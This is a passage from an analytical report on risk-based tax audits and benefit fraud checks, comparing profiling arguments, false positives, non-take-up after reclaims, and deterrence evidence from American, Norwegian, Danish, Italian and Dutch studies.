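The law professor Yoram Margalioth rejects both arguments. He contends in *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective* (2008) that profiling is always efficient when properly implemented, and that the ratchet rests on two questionable assumptions: that searches deter nobody, and that police make the obvious logical mistake of gradually increasing their searches of the group that offends more, when they could search only that group from the start. In Harcourt's city, where offending is fixed, police would catch 800 people immediately if they directed all 10,000 searches at the minority.

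The claim that profiling is always efficient is true in the sense that an agency allowed to treat groups differently can still treat them alike, so its best choice is never worse than equal audit rates. In the tax example, the best allocation leaves 400 evaders whichever group is more responsive, compared with 500 under equal rates. But that allocation audits only L in one version of the example and only H in the other, while an agency that goes by evasion rates will move audits towards H in both.

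Margalioth and Harcourt can therefore both be right about the same agency. Margalioth's claim holds for profiling by marginal response, which sends each audit where it reduces evasion most, while Harcourt's criticism applies to profiling by offence rate, which sends audits where evasion is most common. Selection tuned for accuracy is profiling by offence rate, or by the amount of money evaded, and the IRS encourages this when it judges its selection by the no-change rate.

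Barnes and Harcourt still disagree about whether an agency could ever implement profiling properly. Barnes thinks Harcourt treats the difficulty of measuring responsiveness as insurmountable. She regards both of Harcourt's problems as bad uses of prediction that better data could reduce, though she also notes that Harcourt's model assumes everyone in a group is equally responsive. A machine-learned score makes responsiveness harder to measure because it can sort people into hundreds of small groups, each with its own unknown response.

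Harcourt prefers that agencies select at random. In the example, random selection results in 500 evaders whichever group is more responsive, so it rules out both the worst outcomes and the best ones.

### Choosing audit rates without knowing the response

In *Search Profiling with Partial Knowledge of Deterrence*, Manski (2005) examines what an agency can sensibly do when it does not know how people will respond to searches. The planner in his model wants to minimise the combined cost of offences, punishment and searches. Even for a planner who knows exactly how people will respond, it can be best to search a group that offends less and leave alone a group that offends more, if searches deter only the first group.

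The timing of a search also matters. A search before the harm occurs, such as a check on a benefit claim before the agency pays it, prevents a loss even if it deters nobody. A search after the harm can only deter, and an audit of a filed tax return is closer to this case, although it can recover some of the money.

Manski then assumes that the planner knows only each group's current search rate r, its current offence rate q, and that more searches never increase offending. Suppose each evader costs society a, each audit costs c, and punishment costs nothing. More audits can at most eliminate the remaining evasion, which costs society aq per person. Raising the audit rate above r + aq/c therefore costs more than it could save. If an evader costs €1,000 and an audit €2,000, the limit is 25 percent for H and 20 percent for L. Every row of the table is within these limits, including those with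 the most and the fewest evaders.

To choose among the remaining rates under uncertainty, the planner can use the minimax rule, which picks the rate whose worst case costs least. If the agency cuts audits below the current 10 percent, in the worst case everyone evades, at a cost of €1,000 per person. If it adds audits, in the worst case the extra audits deter nobody and the money is wasted. Under this rule, both groups stay at 10 percent, where the cost per person is known to be €500 in H and €400 in L.

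Under the minimax-regret rule, the agency instead compares each rate with the one that would have been best in hindsight, and picks the rate with the smallest worst-case shortfall. If audits turn out to deter nobody, its regret is the full amount spent on them, €2,000 times the audit rate. If slightly more audits would have ended all evasion, its regret is the evasion that remained, up to €300 per person in H and €200 in L. Balancing these two regrets gives a rate of 10 to 15 percent for H and exactly 10 percent for L. The agency could justify extra audits of H if it had the staff, but neither rule supports taking them from L.

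The results are different for checks made before payment. Suppose a wrongly paid claim costs €1,000, a check costs €100, and the current check rates and error rates are the same as in the tax example. The minimax rule is to check every claim. Minimax regret gives a rate of (aq + cr)/(aq + c), which is 77.5 percent for H and 70 percent for L. Because each check that finds an error prevents a loss, the group with more errors gets more checks even though nobody knows how either group will respond.

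These rules are very cautious because they allow for the possibility that a tiny cut in audits would lead everyone to evade, which cannot happen where employers report most income. Manski also assumes that the planner faces a price per search instead of a fixed staff, and that people cannot change the traits that define their group. If people can change the traits that a risk score uses, the agency can no longer choose each group's audit rate separately, and the problem becomes much harder.

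### A group below the cutoff

A ranked list can shift audits by much more than the change from 10 to 15 percent. If a model scores everyone in H above everyone in L, an agency with 200 audits will use them all in H. When L is the more responsive group, evasion in L then rises to 35 percent and the total reaches 600 evaders, the highest in the table.

Even that estimate may be too low, because it assumes people respond to the last few audits as they did to earlier ones. If people in L know the agency never audits their group, only guilt, stigma or reports from employers and banks limit their evasion.

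People can also discover the cutoff by testing it. Shalizi compares Harcourt's argument to the "carnival booth" method of defeating airport screening, in which a group sends its members on harmless trips to learn whom the system flags, and then uses a member who was not flagged. A business owner could likewise hide a small amount for a few years and hide more if no audit follows. Harcourt's argument requires only that people be somewhat sensitive to the risk of being caught, not that they plan in this way.

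This increase in evasion happens only if people in L notice that their risk has fallen. That is harder than noticing more audits, because nothing happens to them. If people in H notice the change and people in L do not, evasion falls to 25 percent in H and stays at 20 percent in L, so the total number of evaders drops from 500 to 450. If both groups notice, the total rises to 600. The agency catches 50 evaders in both cases, the same number as when it audited the two groups equally.

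## The view that false suspicion drives honest people away from benefits

Many social policy researchers and rights groups worry more about people who follow the rules and get checked anyway than about Harcourt's concern, people who break the rules because nobody checks them. A taxpayer who fears an audit still has to file a return, but a benefit claimant can avoid the risk by not claiming. This deters fraud if the claimant was cheating, but if the claimant was entitled to the money, it is non-take-up, meaning that an eligible person goes without a benefit. Payments fall in both cases, so an agency that judges itself by falling payments will count both as savings.

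People who hold this view also point out that much overpayment is honest error. About six million Dutch households received some €12 billion in 2018 through allowances for rent, healthcare, children and childcare. *Gebruik (en niet-gebruik) van toeslagen in Nederland* (2019), a study by CPB, the Dutch government's economic research bureau, explains that a household's entitlement is often hard to predict, so households regularly get too much or too little. The authorities base payments on expected income and settle up once they know the actual figure. A cleaner who takes on extra shifts in November may then face a demand to repay part of the benefit, without having hidden anything. A member of the Dutch parliament recently put the number of repayment demands in a single year at 658,000.

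Complicated rules have a similar effect. In the United States, low-income workers claim a wage subsidy called the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) on their tax returns, and the official guide to its rules is 38 pages long. *The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners* (Guyton, Leibel and colleagues, 2023) reports an IRS estimate that 43 to 50 percent of claimants claim too much, and adds that researchers generally cannot tell fraud from confusion in the available data.

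### What a good model does when fraud is rare

Suppose that 2 percent of 100,000 claimants commit fraud, and a model flags 5,000 people for a check, including 40 percent of the fraudsters. The model has then flagged 800 of the 2,000 fraudsters and 4,200 people who committed no fraud, so 16 percent of its flags are correct.

The model is still useful, because 5,000 names drawn at random would include only 100 fraudsters on average. It flags 40 percent of fraudsters and 4.3 percent of everyone else. Most of the people it flags are not fraudsters, because non-fraudsters outnumber fraudsters by 49 to 1. The table keeps both rates fixed and changes only how common fraud is.

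| Share of claimants committing fraud | Fraudsters flagged | Others flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400 | 4,243 | 9% |
| 2% | 800 | 4,200 | 16% |
| 5% | 2,000 | 4,071 | 33% |
| 20% | 8,000 | 3,429 | 70% |

The agency's hit rate can look much better than this, because an audit that corrects an honest mistake also counts as a hit. If a fifth of the 4,200 received too much by accident, the hit rate at 2 percent fraud doubles to 33 percent.

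The harm from false positives depends on how people react to a check. If one in ten of the 4,200 honest claimants flagged gives up a benefit out of fear, the agency catches 800 fraudsters and drives away 420 honest people. If each claim is worth €3,000 a year, annual payments fall by €3.66 million, of which €1.26 million comes from the honest people driven away. Fear can also spread to the 93,800 honest claimants the model never flagged. If only 1 percent of them stopped claiming, that would be 938 people, more than the number of fraudsters caught. Base rates alone are not enough to tell whether the true figures are close to these.

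### What people do after a reclaim

The most direct evidence comes from two experiments in which everyone was entitled to the benefit, so anyone who gave it up lost money. *Financial stress by design* (Simonse, 2024) describes them as the first to test whether reclaims cause non-take-up. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plans, and 472 British participants provided usable data.

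Participants managed an imaginary household for six simulated months. Each month they did a short typing task, received a salary of £1,525, paid expenses of £2,010 and got a benefit to cover the gap. Some received the right amount, while others received £250 a month too much and then had to pay back £1,500. The repayment cancelled out the overpayment, so participants who had to repay were left with the same amount of money as those who did not. Everyone then decided whether to keep receiving the benefit. Those who gave it up could not finish with a positive balance and so lost a £1 bonus.

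In the first experiment, with 193 participants, 35 percent of those who faced a reclaim gave up the benefit, compared with 6 percent of those who did not. The second experiment, with 279 participants, added a group who had to pay an unexpected garage bill as large as the reclaim. This time 31 percent gave up the benefit after a reclaim, 4 percent after the garage bill and 9 percent after neither. People were therefore reacting to the reclaim itself and not just to a sudden expense.

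The researchers also expected reclaims to make people more likely to give up the benefit when they left them in debt. Among participants who faced a reclaim, those who ended up £270 in debt gave up the benefit more often than those who ended up £30 in credit (41 versus 29 percent in the first experiment, and 43 versus 23 percent in the second). But the planned tests did not show that debt strengthened the effect of a reclaim, and the evidence that it did comes from exploratory comparisons.

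These are large effects, but the stakes were tiny and each session lasted less than 20 minutes. A family that needs the money for rent might accept the risk of another reclaim. The reclaims in the game were also correct, and nobody accused the participants of anything. A false accusation could well frighten people more, but the experiments did not test one.

Real claimants have described the same reaction. In interviews with low-income Dutch households, the main reason people gave for avoiding benefits was fear of having to pay money back. "I don't want to use any more welfare, because I don't want debt," one said.

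In *Do reclaims trigger non-take-up of social welfare?*, Simonse proposed a test using Dutch administrative data. It would compare an early and a later version of the records of what each household received in a year. If the later version shows a lower amount, the household faced a reclaim. The researchers would then check whether households that were still eligible received healthcare benefit the following year. No results appear to have been published yet. Even a clear pattern would be hard to interpret, because many reclaims happen when a household's income turns out higher than expected. That household may be entitled to less the next year and decide that claiming is not worth the trouble.

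### How much fear explains in Dutch surveys

Surveys have found a weaker link than the interviews and experiments. In July 2020, Simonse and co-authors surveyed 905 people who appeared to be eligible for healthcare or child support benefits, all members of a panel drawn at random from the Dutch population. People's belief about whether they were eligible best explained whether they claimed. Fear of having to repay benefits was linked to that belief only for healthcare benefits, and only in exploratory analyses. Fear may therefore act partly by making people doubt their entitlement, but it does not seem to explain much of Dutch non-take-up.

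The survey took place before the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefit affair, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. A larger survey followed in the city of Groningen in the summer of 2023. The city invited just over 10,000 people who had received an energy allowance for low-income households, and 3,581 completed the questionnaire. Each person read a short description of an imaginary benefit and estimated how likely they were to apply. The researcher randomly varied five features of the description. Some versions, but not others, warned that people would have to repay money they were not entitled to and might be fined if they had deliberately given false information.

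On average, respondents put their chance of not applying at 37 percent. The warning about reclaims and fines raised this figure only slightly. Having to send in a year of bank statements also put people off, and so did having to spend the money only on bills approved by the city. People with low trust in government put their chance of not applying about nine percentage points higher than people with high trust, but trust was not randomly assigned, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the gap.

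The warning's small effect does not show that people are unafraid. Dutch welfare policy has emphasised fraud for over 20 years, and respondents who read no warning probably already knew that they might have to pay money back. The experiment measures how much a reminder adds to existing fear. The survey may also have missed the most fearful people, who are unlikely to fill in a questionnaire from the city about benefits.

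Fear and ordinary inconvenience explain other Dutch data about equally well. Verberk, Hofland and colleagues (2025) found in *Onbenut recht* that people are less likely to use an allowance when they are entitled to a smaller amount. One would expect this if claiming involves the same worry or the same paperwork whatever the amount. Non-take-up is also relatively high among the self-employed, a quarter of whom do not apply for rent allowance. Their incomes are hard to predict, which puts them at risk of having to repay an allowance but also makes it harder for them to know whether they qualify.

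### Half a million American mail audits

The best evidence on real audits comes from the EITC. A mail audit begins with a letter asking the taxpayer to prove the claim, for example with a birth certificate or school records showing where a child lives. The IRS holds the refund in the meantime. If the taxpayer doesn't answer, it sends further notices and eventually refuses the credit.

Guyton and colleagues studied returns that the IRS had flagged and scored for risk between 2008 and 2015. Selection depended partly on the volume of incoming returns at the time, so the IRS audited some people and passed over others with similar scores. The researchers compared about 510,000 audited returns with about 980,000 scored but unaudited returns, and weighted the two groups to make them alike. Most of the returns had scores in the top 3 percent of all EITC claims. The IRS does not disclose how it calculates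 the score, so the results apply to risk-based audits and cannot be attributed to machine learning in particular.

A year later, about 65 percent of the unaudited group claimed the credit, and the share among audited people was about 30 percentage points lower. After seven years the gap had shrunk to between 5 and 7 points, mainly because people in the unaudited group also stopped claiming, many perhaps because their children had grown too old to qualify. Over those seven years, audited people with self-employment income received on average $5,200 less in refunds than similar unaudited people, and other audited wage earners received $7,000 less.

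Slightly more than 90 percent of these audits ended with the IRS refusing the credit in full, a high success rate by the usual measure. But in more than half of the audits, the letters were undeliverable or the taxpayer never replied. Only about 15 percent ended with the taxpayer signing a form to accept the refusal. A model trained on these outcomes would learn from unanswered audits as if they were proven errors, so it would rate people who move often or struggle with official letters as less compliant than they are.

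Claiming fell almost as much among people whose letters never arrived as among people who received them. Those who never got the letter cannot have been reacting to its contents. They lost a refund, and many may not have known why. Some of the fall may also come from the extra form a taxpayer has to file to claim the credit again after a refusal. Some tax software cannot send this form electronically.

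It remains unknown whether the people who stopped claiming the credit were entitled to it. In the year after the audit, children on audited returns were 7 to 8 percentage points more likely than those on unaudited returns to appear on someone else's return. When Guyton and colleagues counted credits claimed by either the original taxpayer or someone else with the same children, the fall was about 20 points instead of 30. Roughly a third of the lost claims therefore reappeared elsewhere, perhaps with a parent or grandparent who was the right person to claim. An earlier version of their paper found that most of the reduction seemed to be in claims that the IRS might have flagged for noncompliance. This suggests that the audits deterred some improper claims, but a flag does not prove that a claim is wrong.

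Fewer than one in ten audited people proved their claim in full. They are the study's closest match to a group of known false positives. A year later, their claim rate was 7 to 9 percentage points lower than the unaudited group's, after allowing for earlier differences. If the audit caused this, it deterred people who had just shown that they were entitled. But the pattern is not clear in the full set of audits, where the claim rate of people who proved their claim was about 2 points lower for the self-employed and about 5 points higher for wage earners. Guyton and colleagues call these comparisons naive, because people who prove their claims differ from the rest in other ways.

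The people with the highest predicted chance of an audit were also the most likely to keep claiming after one. Guyton and colleagues suggest that very high-risk taxpayers persist in noncompliance and that audits do not deter them. But audit outcomes varied little with the predicted chance of selection, so the selection criteria did not clearly separate bad claims from good ones within this group. Some of the people who kept claiming may have been confident that they qualified.

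### Using a risk score without an accusation

An experiment at New Mexico's unemployment agency suggests that a risk score can encourage honesty without an audit. Claimants there must report every week whether they have worked, and the agency reduces their benefit if they have earned money. For three weeks in August and September 2016, the agency randomly assigned 9,833 claimants to see either a pop-up message or no message when they reported no work. Some messages said that nearly everyone in the claimant's county reported earnings accurately. Others mentioned checks, penalties or the harm to other unemployed people.

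A machine-learning model also gave every weekly claim a fraud risk score from 1 to 100. About 4.4 percent of claims in the control group disclosed work, and the messages raised this by half a percentage point on average, which was not statistically significant. But disclosure doubled from 3.5 to 7.1 percent among claims with scores of 80 or more, while it did not rise among claims with lower scores.

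This result counts against the idea that fraud scores mainly pick out honest people. Some claimants in the group the model flagged were hiding work and would admit it when prompted. A mistaken flag would also do much less harm if it only triggered a message. If the agency in the earlier example used its score this way, the 4,200 people who had committed no fraud would see a pop-up and could carry on with their claims, whereas an American mail audit would have held back their refunds.

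The experiment did not test such targeting, however. Everyone in the treatment group who reported no work saw a message, whatever their risk score, and the researchers compared risk levels afterwards. The gains were also modest, as the messages led high-scoring claimants to disclose about $23,000 in extra earnings over the three weeks. The experiment recorded only what people wrote on the claims they submitted, so it would have missed entitled people whom a message frightened out of claiming the next week.

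### What penalties change

Dunton (2026), in *DWP gives back thousands of pounds in wrongly-collected fraud penalties*, reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) estimates it lost £6.8 billion to fraud in 2025–26. When the department has enough evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction, it can offer a claimant a penalty of half the overpayment, up to £5,000, instead of prosecuting. It can also impose a £50 penalty for a careless error.

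For DWP's *Qualitative research into the behavioural impact of the penalties regime* (2025), a research company interviewed 48 people who had received one of these penalties or a conviction. Most had known little about the penalties beforehand, and those who knew of them thought they applied only to real fraudsters, meaning people who repeatedly took large sums and spent them on luxuries. The penalties had therefore done little to deter them. But the researchers could not have found strong deterrence in this group, because anyone the threat of a penalty had kept honest would not have received one.

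Afterwards, many said they understood their duty to report changes and took it more seriously. Some reported more than DWP wanted. One joint claimant now reported every small change, until staff on the phone asked why.

One person instead stopped claiming for fear of another investigation, despite being eligible and needing the money. Another handed the claim to a spouse, and a third asked relatives to give birthday money in cash so that DWP would not see it. A single reform of penalties could thus lead some people to report more accurately, others to give up benefits they are entitled to, and others to hide money better.

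These accounts show that all three reactions occur, but they come from 48 volunteers and so cannot show how common each one is. DWP had found all the volunteers at fault, and although many disputed the finding, they are not known false positives. Some said they had accepted a penalty because they felt unable to face a court. An agency that counts every accepted penalty as confirmed fraud will include such cases in its statistics, and possibly in its training data.

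People can also be afraid without giving up a benefit. In the Scottish Government's *Social Security Experience Panels*, several claimants described panic when a letter arrived about a problem with their benefits, and many worried that intimidating language about fraud could harm vulnerable people. This distress matters in itself, but the panels did not measure whether anyone stopped claiming.

### Separating deterred fraud from deterred entitlement

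Very few studies can show whether a check deterred a cheat or an entitled person. Simonse's experiments can, because the researchers decided who was entitled, but they used imaginary households. Guyton and colleagues followed real claimants but could not establish who remained eligible. The New Mexico experiment measured disclosure and did not follow people who left.

This is a version of the selective labels problem, because an agency has no label for a person who has stopped making claims.

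A better study would start with claimants whom a model has flagged and choose at random which of them to check. A year later, the researchers would use income, household and insurance records to work out who in each group was still entitled, including people who no longer claimed. Suppose that 12 percent of entitled people in the unchecked group had stopped claiming, compared with 17 percent in the checked group. The difference of 5 percentage points would be the share of entitled people whom the checks deterred from claiming. The same comparison among people who were not entitled would show how much overclaiming the checks deterred, though separating fraud from honest error would require evidence of intent.

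Dutch records make much of this possible, at least for single adults and married couples, whose entitlement is easiest to calculate. Entitlement to the EITC is harder to establish because it can depend on where a child sleeps, which tax records do not reliably show. Researchers could contact a random sample of people who stopped claiming the EITC after an audit, help them gather documents and assess their entitlement without threatening a penalty. They would need to do the same for people who stopped without an audit, since many families leave the programme every year for ordinary reasons.

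## What a risk-based audit does to later tax returns

Researchers can follow people more easily after a tax audit than after a benefit check, because most taxpayers have to file again the next year. Of the main studies that have followed taxpayers after an audit, only one, from Norway, covers audits selected by a machine-learned model. In that study, people with high risk scores improved their reporting much more than average. But a Danish study of random audits found that deliberate evaders hardly changed their reporting.

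### Why suspicious returns improve on their own

A return often looks suspicious because something unusual happened that year. A nurse who works away from home for a year may claim large deductions for food and lodging and get a high risk score. The next year she is back home and her deductions fall to normal, with or without an audit. If the agency compared her returns before and after an audit, it would credit the audit with the whole drop in deductions.

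This effect, known as mean reversion, can be large. In *Compliance effects of risk-based tax audits*, Løyland, Raaum and colleagues (2019) followed Norwegians who claimed high deductions in 2013 but were not selected for a random audit. Their average claim fell from 49,091 kroner (NOK, then about six to the dollar) in 2013 to NOK 36,267 in 2014 and NOK 29,615 in 2015, a 40 percent drop in two years without the audit.

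Mean reversion can also make an audit look harmful. People with exceptionally high incomes in one year tend to earn less later, and so pay less tax. An earlier study of American audits concluded that they reduced the tax later paid by the top fifth of earners, but it compared audited people with others whose high-income year had come earlier or later. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2023) attributed the result to mean reversion. The negative effect disappeared once the comparison accounted for how many years had passed.

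Random audits avoid the problem because mean reversion affects audited and unaudited people equally. But they mostly reach people the agency would not normally select. Agencies also usually tell these people that they were chosen at random, so they have no reason to think their returns looked suspicious. Researchers therefore need to study suspicious returns that were selected for audit partly by chance.

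### Norwegians on either side of a cutoff

The Norwegian tax administration fills in most of a wage earner's return using reports from employers, banks and others. The wage earner can then add deductions for expenses such as travel to work, interest or childcare. In 2013 about 300,000 people added large amounts under one or two of 29 types of deduction, and the administration audited 15,000 of them at random. It used the results to train a machine-learning model that predicts from about 50 characteristics whether a claim will fail an audit. Because the training cases were chosen at random, the model avoided the selective labels problem within this group.

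The following year, the model scored everyone with large self-reported deductions, and the administration audited about 6,500 people with scores above a cutoff. The cutoff was 0.82 in two of the programme's three audits and 0.92 in the third. Løyland and colleagues compared people just above the cutoff with people just below it. Where the cutoff was 0.82, someone who scored 0.83 was very similar to someone who scored 0.81, but the administration audited only the first. Nobody could aim for a score just under the cutoff, because the formula was complicated and the cutoff depended on how many audits the staff could handle. Age, sex and earlier deductions also showed no jump at the cutoff.

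The model-selected audits reduced self-reported deductions on the next return by an average of NOK 10,858, about five times the effect of the random audits.

| | Random audits, 2013 | Audits just above the cutoff, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment rate, audited people | 20% | 63% |
| Adjustment rate, comparison group | 6% | 12% |
| Extra adjustment per audit | NOK 4,531 | NOK 27,341 |
| Fall in deductions the next year | NOK 2,135 | NOK 10,858 |
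| Fall as a share of the adjustment | 47% | 45% |

Some people in the comparison groups had adjustments too, because the administration also runs rule-based checks. Dividing the averages in the last column gives 40 percent rather than 45, because the researchers estimated the share at the cutoff and the average adjustment over a wider range of scores. The estimate of NOK 10,858 is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly NOK 5,500 to NOK 16,200.

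These audits were done by mail, and the administration writes to people only if it cannot approve a claim with the information it already has. Many people whose claims were not adjusted therefore never knew they had been audited. Løyland and colleagues assume that only people whose claims were adjusted changed their behaviour. On that assumption, these people reduced their deductions the next year by about NOK 14,400 each after a random audit and NOK 22,200 each after a model-selected one.

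The response was thus nearly the same for each krone of adjustment. The model-selected audits had a larger effect because they found more and bigger errors. Among the random audits, the response per krone also varied little with risk score. The next year's deductions fell by 43 percent of the adjustment at a score of 0.4, 46 percent at 0.6 and 47 percent at 0.8. In the second year, the share dropped from 47 to 38 percent as the score rose, so the effect may fade a little faster among the riskiest people.

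This is strong evidence that accurate selection can increase specific deterrence, though it does not cover people who were not audited. The outcome measured is deductions claimed, whether or not people were entitled to them. Someone who gives up a valid deduction after an audit therefore looks more compliant, just as an entitled person who gives up a benefit looks like a saving. Audits above the cutoff reduced the share of people who claimed any extra deductions by 11.6 percentage points, and some of those people may have had valid claims. After the random audits, deductions fell slightly more for the whole household than for the audited person, so couples did not simply move deductions to the other partner's return.

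### How far down the list to audit

Norway taxes income after deductions at 23 percent, so reducing deductions by NOK 1,000 brings in NOK 230. Løyland and colleagues used the random audits to estimate how much tax an audit brings in at different risk scores, counting both the adjustment itself and the change in tax over the next two years.

| Risk score | Tax from the adjustment (NOK) | Tax from the next two years (NOK) | Total (NOK) |
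|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 147 | 366 | 513 |
| 0.4 | 1,124 | 1,007 | 2,131 |
| 0.6 | 2,100 | 1,795 | 3,895 |
| 0.8 | 3,076 | 2,633 | 5,709 |

One audit takes a third of an auditor's day and costs about NOK 1,330 in wages. It therefore breaks even at a score between 0.2 and 0.4, far below the cutoff of 0.82. The average score among people with large deductions was 0.38, so an administration that audited everyone above the break-even score would audit a large part of the group. Without the effect on later tax returns, the break-even score would be between 0.4 and 0.6, still well below the cutoff.

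The break-even score is sensitive to the cost of an audit. Boning and colleagues found that wages for hours spent on audits were only 20 percent of the full cost of in-person audits in the United States. If overheads tripled the Norwegian cost, the break-even score would be about 0.6, and if they raised it fivefold, even an audit at a score of 0.8 would lose money over two years. Norwegian mail audits probably need much less overhead than American visits. The table may also understate the gains at the highest scores, because it assumes a straight-line relationship, and audits near the cutoff led to adjustments about twice as large as the line predicts.

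The calculation gives no weight to what audited people lose, which Løyland and colleagues acknowledge is hard to justify when the error came from confusion about the rules. A later version of the study, *Evaluating compliance gains of expanding tax enforcement* (Løyland, Raaum and colleagues, 2024), estimated that the response over three years was about as large as the adjustment. It again concluded that the administration could raise more revenue net of costs with a considerably lower cutoff.

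### Honest mistakes and deliberate evasion in Denmark

*Tax Audits* (Christiansen, 2024) describes what happened after more than 17,000 random audits of self-employed Danes between 2006 and 2017. Tax officers had recorded the seriousness of each case of noncompliance and the taxpayer's apparent willingness to follow the rules. Christiansen used these records to separate honest mistakes from deliberate evasion, and compared audited people with others who were audited later.

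People who had made honest mistakes paid more tax afterwards, and over five years the increase added up to 340 percent of the adjustment. Deliberate evaders' payments rose immediately by 38 percent of the adjustment but hardly changed in the long term. Christiansen attributes the immediate rise to rules that allow people to defer tax.

The size of the adjustment is therefore a poor measure of an audit's value. Correcting an honest mistake of 1,000 kroner brings in 4,400 kroner in total, counting the later payments. An audit of a deliberate evader would have to recover 4,400 kroner immediately to raise as much.

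Christiansen tested what would happen if the agency targeted people likely to make honest mistakes instead of the least compliant, its usual targets. Models trained on audits from 2006–2012 ranked taxpayers audited in 2014–2017, and those at the top of the list were selected. This would have raised 87 percent more revenue than the usual approach, including later payments. Because the audits were random, the results did not depend on whom officials had previously chosen to audit.

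But an agency that adopted this approach would shift audits from people who cheat to people who try to follow the rules. Christiansen warns that taxpayers may see this as unfair and become less compliant overall. The simulated gain also doesn't account for how evaders might respond if they notice that the agency has stopped auditing them. Christiansen suggests that personalised letters or emails could correct mistakes more cheaply. *Comparing compliance effects and costs of hard and soft tax enforcement* (Kotsadam, Løyland and colleagues, 2024) tested this option against audits in Norway.

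### Why high-risk Norwegians responded and Danish evaders did not

The two results are compatible if many of the high-risk Norwegians had made honest mistakes. The Norwegian model gives a high score to anyone whose deductions are likely to fail an audit, whether that person is cheating or has misunderstood the rules. Løyland and colleagues sorted people by risk score and Christiansen sorted them by intent, but neither study sorted them by both.

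Confusion seems to be common among Norwegians who claim deductions. In *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?*, Hebous, Jia and colleagues (2020) studied the "Other deductions" part of the return, which covers items such as home office costs and investment fees. Between 2009 and 2011, the tax administration randomly audited about a tenth of the people who claimed between NOK 5,000 and NOK 50,000 in that part. About 36 percent of those audited had made incorrect claims, but fewer than 1 percent received a penalty.

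People whose claims were corrected still reduced their claims in later years, by 12 percent in the first year and 5 percent in the fifth. In the audited year they had claimed about as much as people whose claims needed no correction, but in other years they claimed less, which is more consistent with an occasional mistake than with a habit of evasion. The audits had no detectable effect on the gross income people reported, as one might expect if they had learned a rule about deductions rather than become more afraid of the tax administration in general.

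The size of the responses also fits this explanation. In Denmark, the response to an honest mistake averaged 68 percent of the adjustment a year, while deliberate evaders had almost no lasting response. If honest mistakes accounted for two thirds of the adjusted money, the combined response would be about 45 percent, which matches the Norwegian figure. The comparison is rough because one study measured deductions and the other measured tax payments.

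Wage earners and the self-employed also learn different things from an audit. A wage earner whose travel claim is rejected learns that the administration can check such claims, and has few other ways to hide income. A shop owner may learn which cash sales the auditor found and which the auditor missed.

Part of the contrast may come from how the Danish officers judged intent. If they tended to call large errors deliberate, the evader group would include some people who had made a large one-off mistake. The audit would not change these people's later returns, because they would not have repeated the mistake anyway.

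### How long the effect lasts

If the later response were always the same share of the adjustment, an agency could ignore it when choosing whom to audit, because the audits that recover the most money now would also bring in the most later. Boning and colleagues assume a constant share when they estimate the total return on American audits.

"A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution" uses random in-person audits of returns from 2006 to 2014 and matches each audited person with an unaudited person who had a similar return and income. The average audit brought in $1,026 initially and about $300 in extra tax a year afterwards. The effect showed no clear decline over 14 years, although the estimates for the last few years are imprecise. Discounted at 3 percent a year, the later payments came to $3,258, or 3.2 times the initial amount.

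The annual response in the American study, about 30 percent of the initial amount, is lower than in the first two years of the Norwegian study and close to the later Norwegian estimate, which averages roughly a third a year over three years. The American total is much larger mainly because Boning and colleagues followed people for longer.

They also looked at ordinary in-person audits, which the IRS does not select at random, and estimated later payments of about 2.5 times the initial amount. This comparison is less reliable, because audited people may differ from their matches in ways the data do not show. But it suggests that the large effect is not limited to random audits.

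Later payments were a similar multiple of the initial amount across most of the income distribution, though the estimates for the top 1 percent are too imprecise to be useful. Including later payments, an extra dollar spent on audits brings in more than $12 from people in the top tenth of incomes and about $5 from people in the bottom half.

People within an income group may respond differently to an audit even if the multiple is constant across groups. Boning and colleagues did not separate mistakes from deliberate evasion, so their average of 3.2 could combine large responses from confused taxpayers with none from evaders. Their estimates are 2.8 for people with business income and 3.8 for people without it. This difference is in the same direction as in the Danish results, but the estimates are too uncertain to establish that the two groups differ.

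### Visits and letters

The same risk score can lead to very different kinds of audit. Beer and colleagues compared face-to-face audits with mail audits, using data on about 380,000 self-employed Americans for tax year 2014. More than 3,000 of them had a face-to-face audit and almost 14,000 had a mail audit. The researchers weighted unaudited people to resemble the audited ones on over 200 variables, including the IRS's risk score, and compared how the tax reported by audited and unaudited people changed over time. These were ordinary risk-based audits, but the study did not isolate those that a machine-learned model had selected.

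The timing of the audit mattered as well as its type. Audits counted as early if they began before the taxpayer filed the next return and late if they began afterward.

| Type of audit | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face | Reported tax up 42% over two years | Reported tax up 21% |
| Mail | Down 3% in the first year, 6% in the second | Up 26% in the first year after the audit |

The results were similar for audits of returns from 2010 to 2013. About half of all mail audits are early, so the negative result matters for a programme that relies on letters. The fall was small in dollar terms, at $71 in the first year and $127 in the second, compared with an increase of $1,294 after late mail audits.

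Beer and colleagues do not know why early letters had this effect. Differences in the tax issues covered do not explain it, and late letters are just as impersonal. Many people may not take a letter seriously, since 40 percent of recipients respond to neither the audit notice nor the formal demand that follows, but that would apply to late letters too. The fall came mainly from people who reported no taxable income and from the top quarter by income, who had more than $70,000.

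An early letter and a late letter can lead to the same adjustment but have opposite effects on the next return. An agency that judged these audits by their hit rate would miss this difference.

### Audits that find nothing

An accurate model leads to fewer audits that end without an adjustment. This reduction would matter most if such audits made people less compliant, which may happen when an auditor overlooks hidden income.

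The Norwegian cutoff study cannot show whether people comply less after passing an audit, because many of those who passed never knew about the audit. In the study by Hebous and colleagues, many did know, because the administration had asked them for documents. Their later claims did not change clearly in any of the six years after the audit. In the first year, claims fell by an estimated NOK 400, with a margin of error from a fall of about 7 percent of the original claim to a rise of 4 percent. When the researchers matched people more closely, the estimates became small increases, almost all statistically insignificant. A large loss of compliance is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

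Mazzolini, Pagani and Santoro (2021), in *The deterrence effect of real-world operational tax audits on self-employed taxpayers*, compared people who had undergone ordinary Italian audits with similar unaudited people. They found a lasting increase in reported income after an audit, but no increase when the revenue agency assessed no extra income. These cases included people whom the agency had told to pay more before it admitted its mistake and cancelled the demand. Such people resemble the false positives that worry critics of benefit checks.

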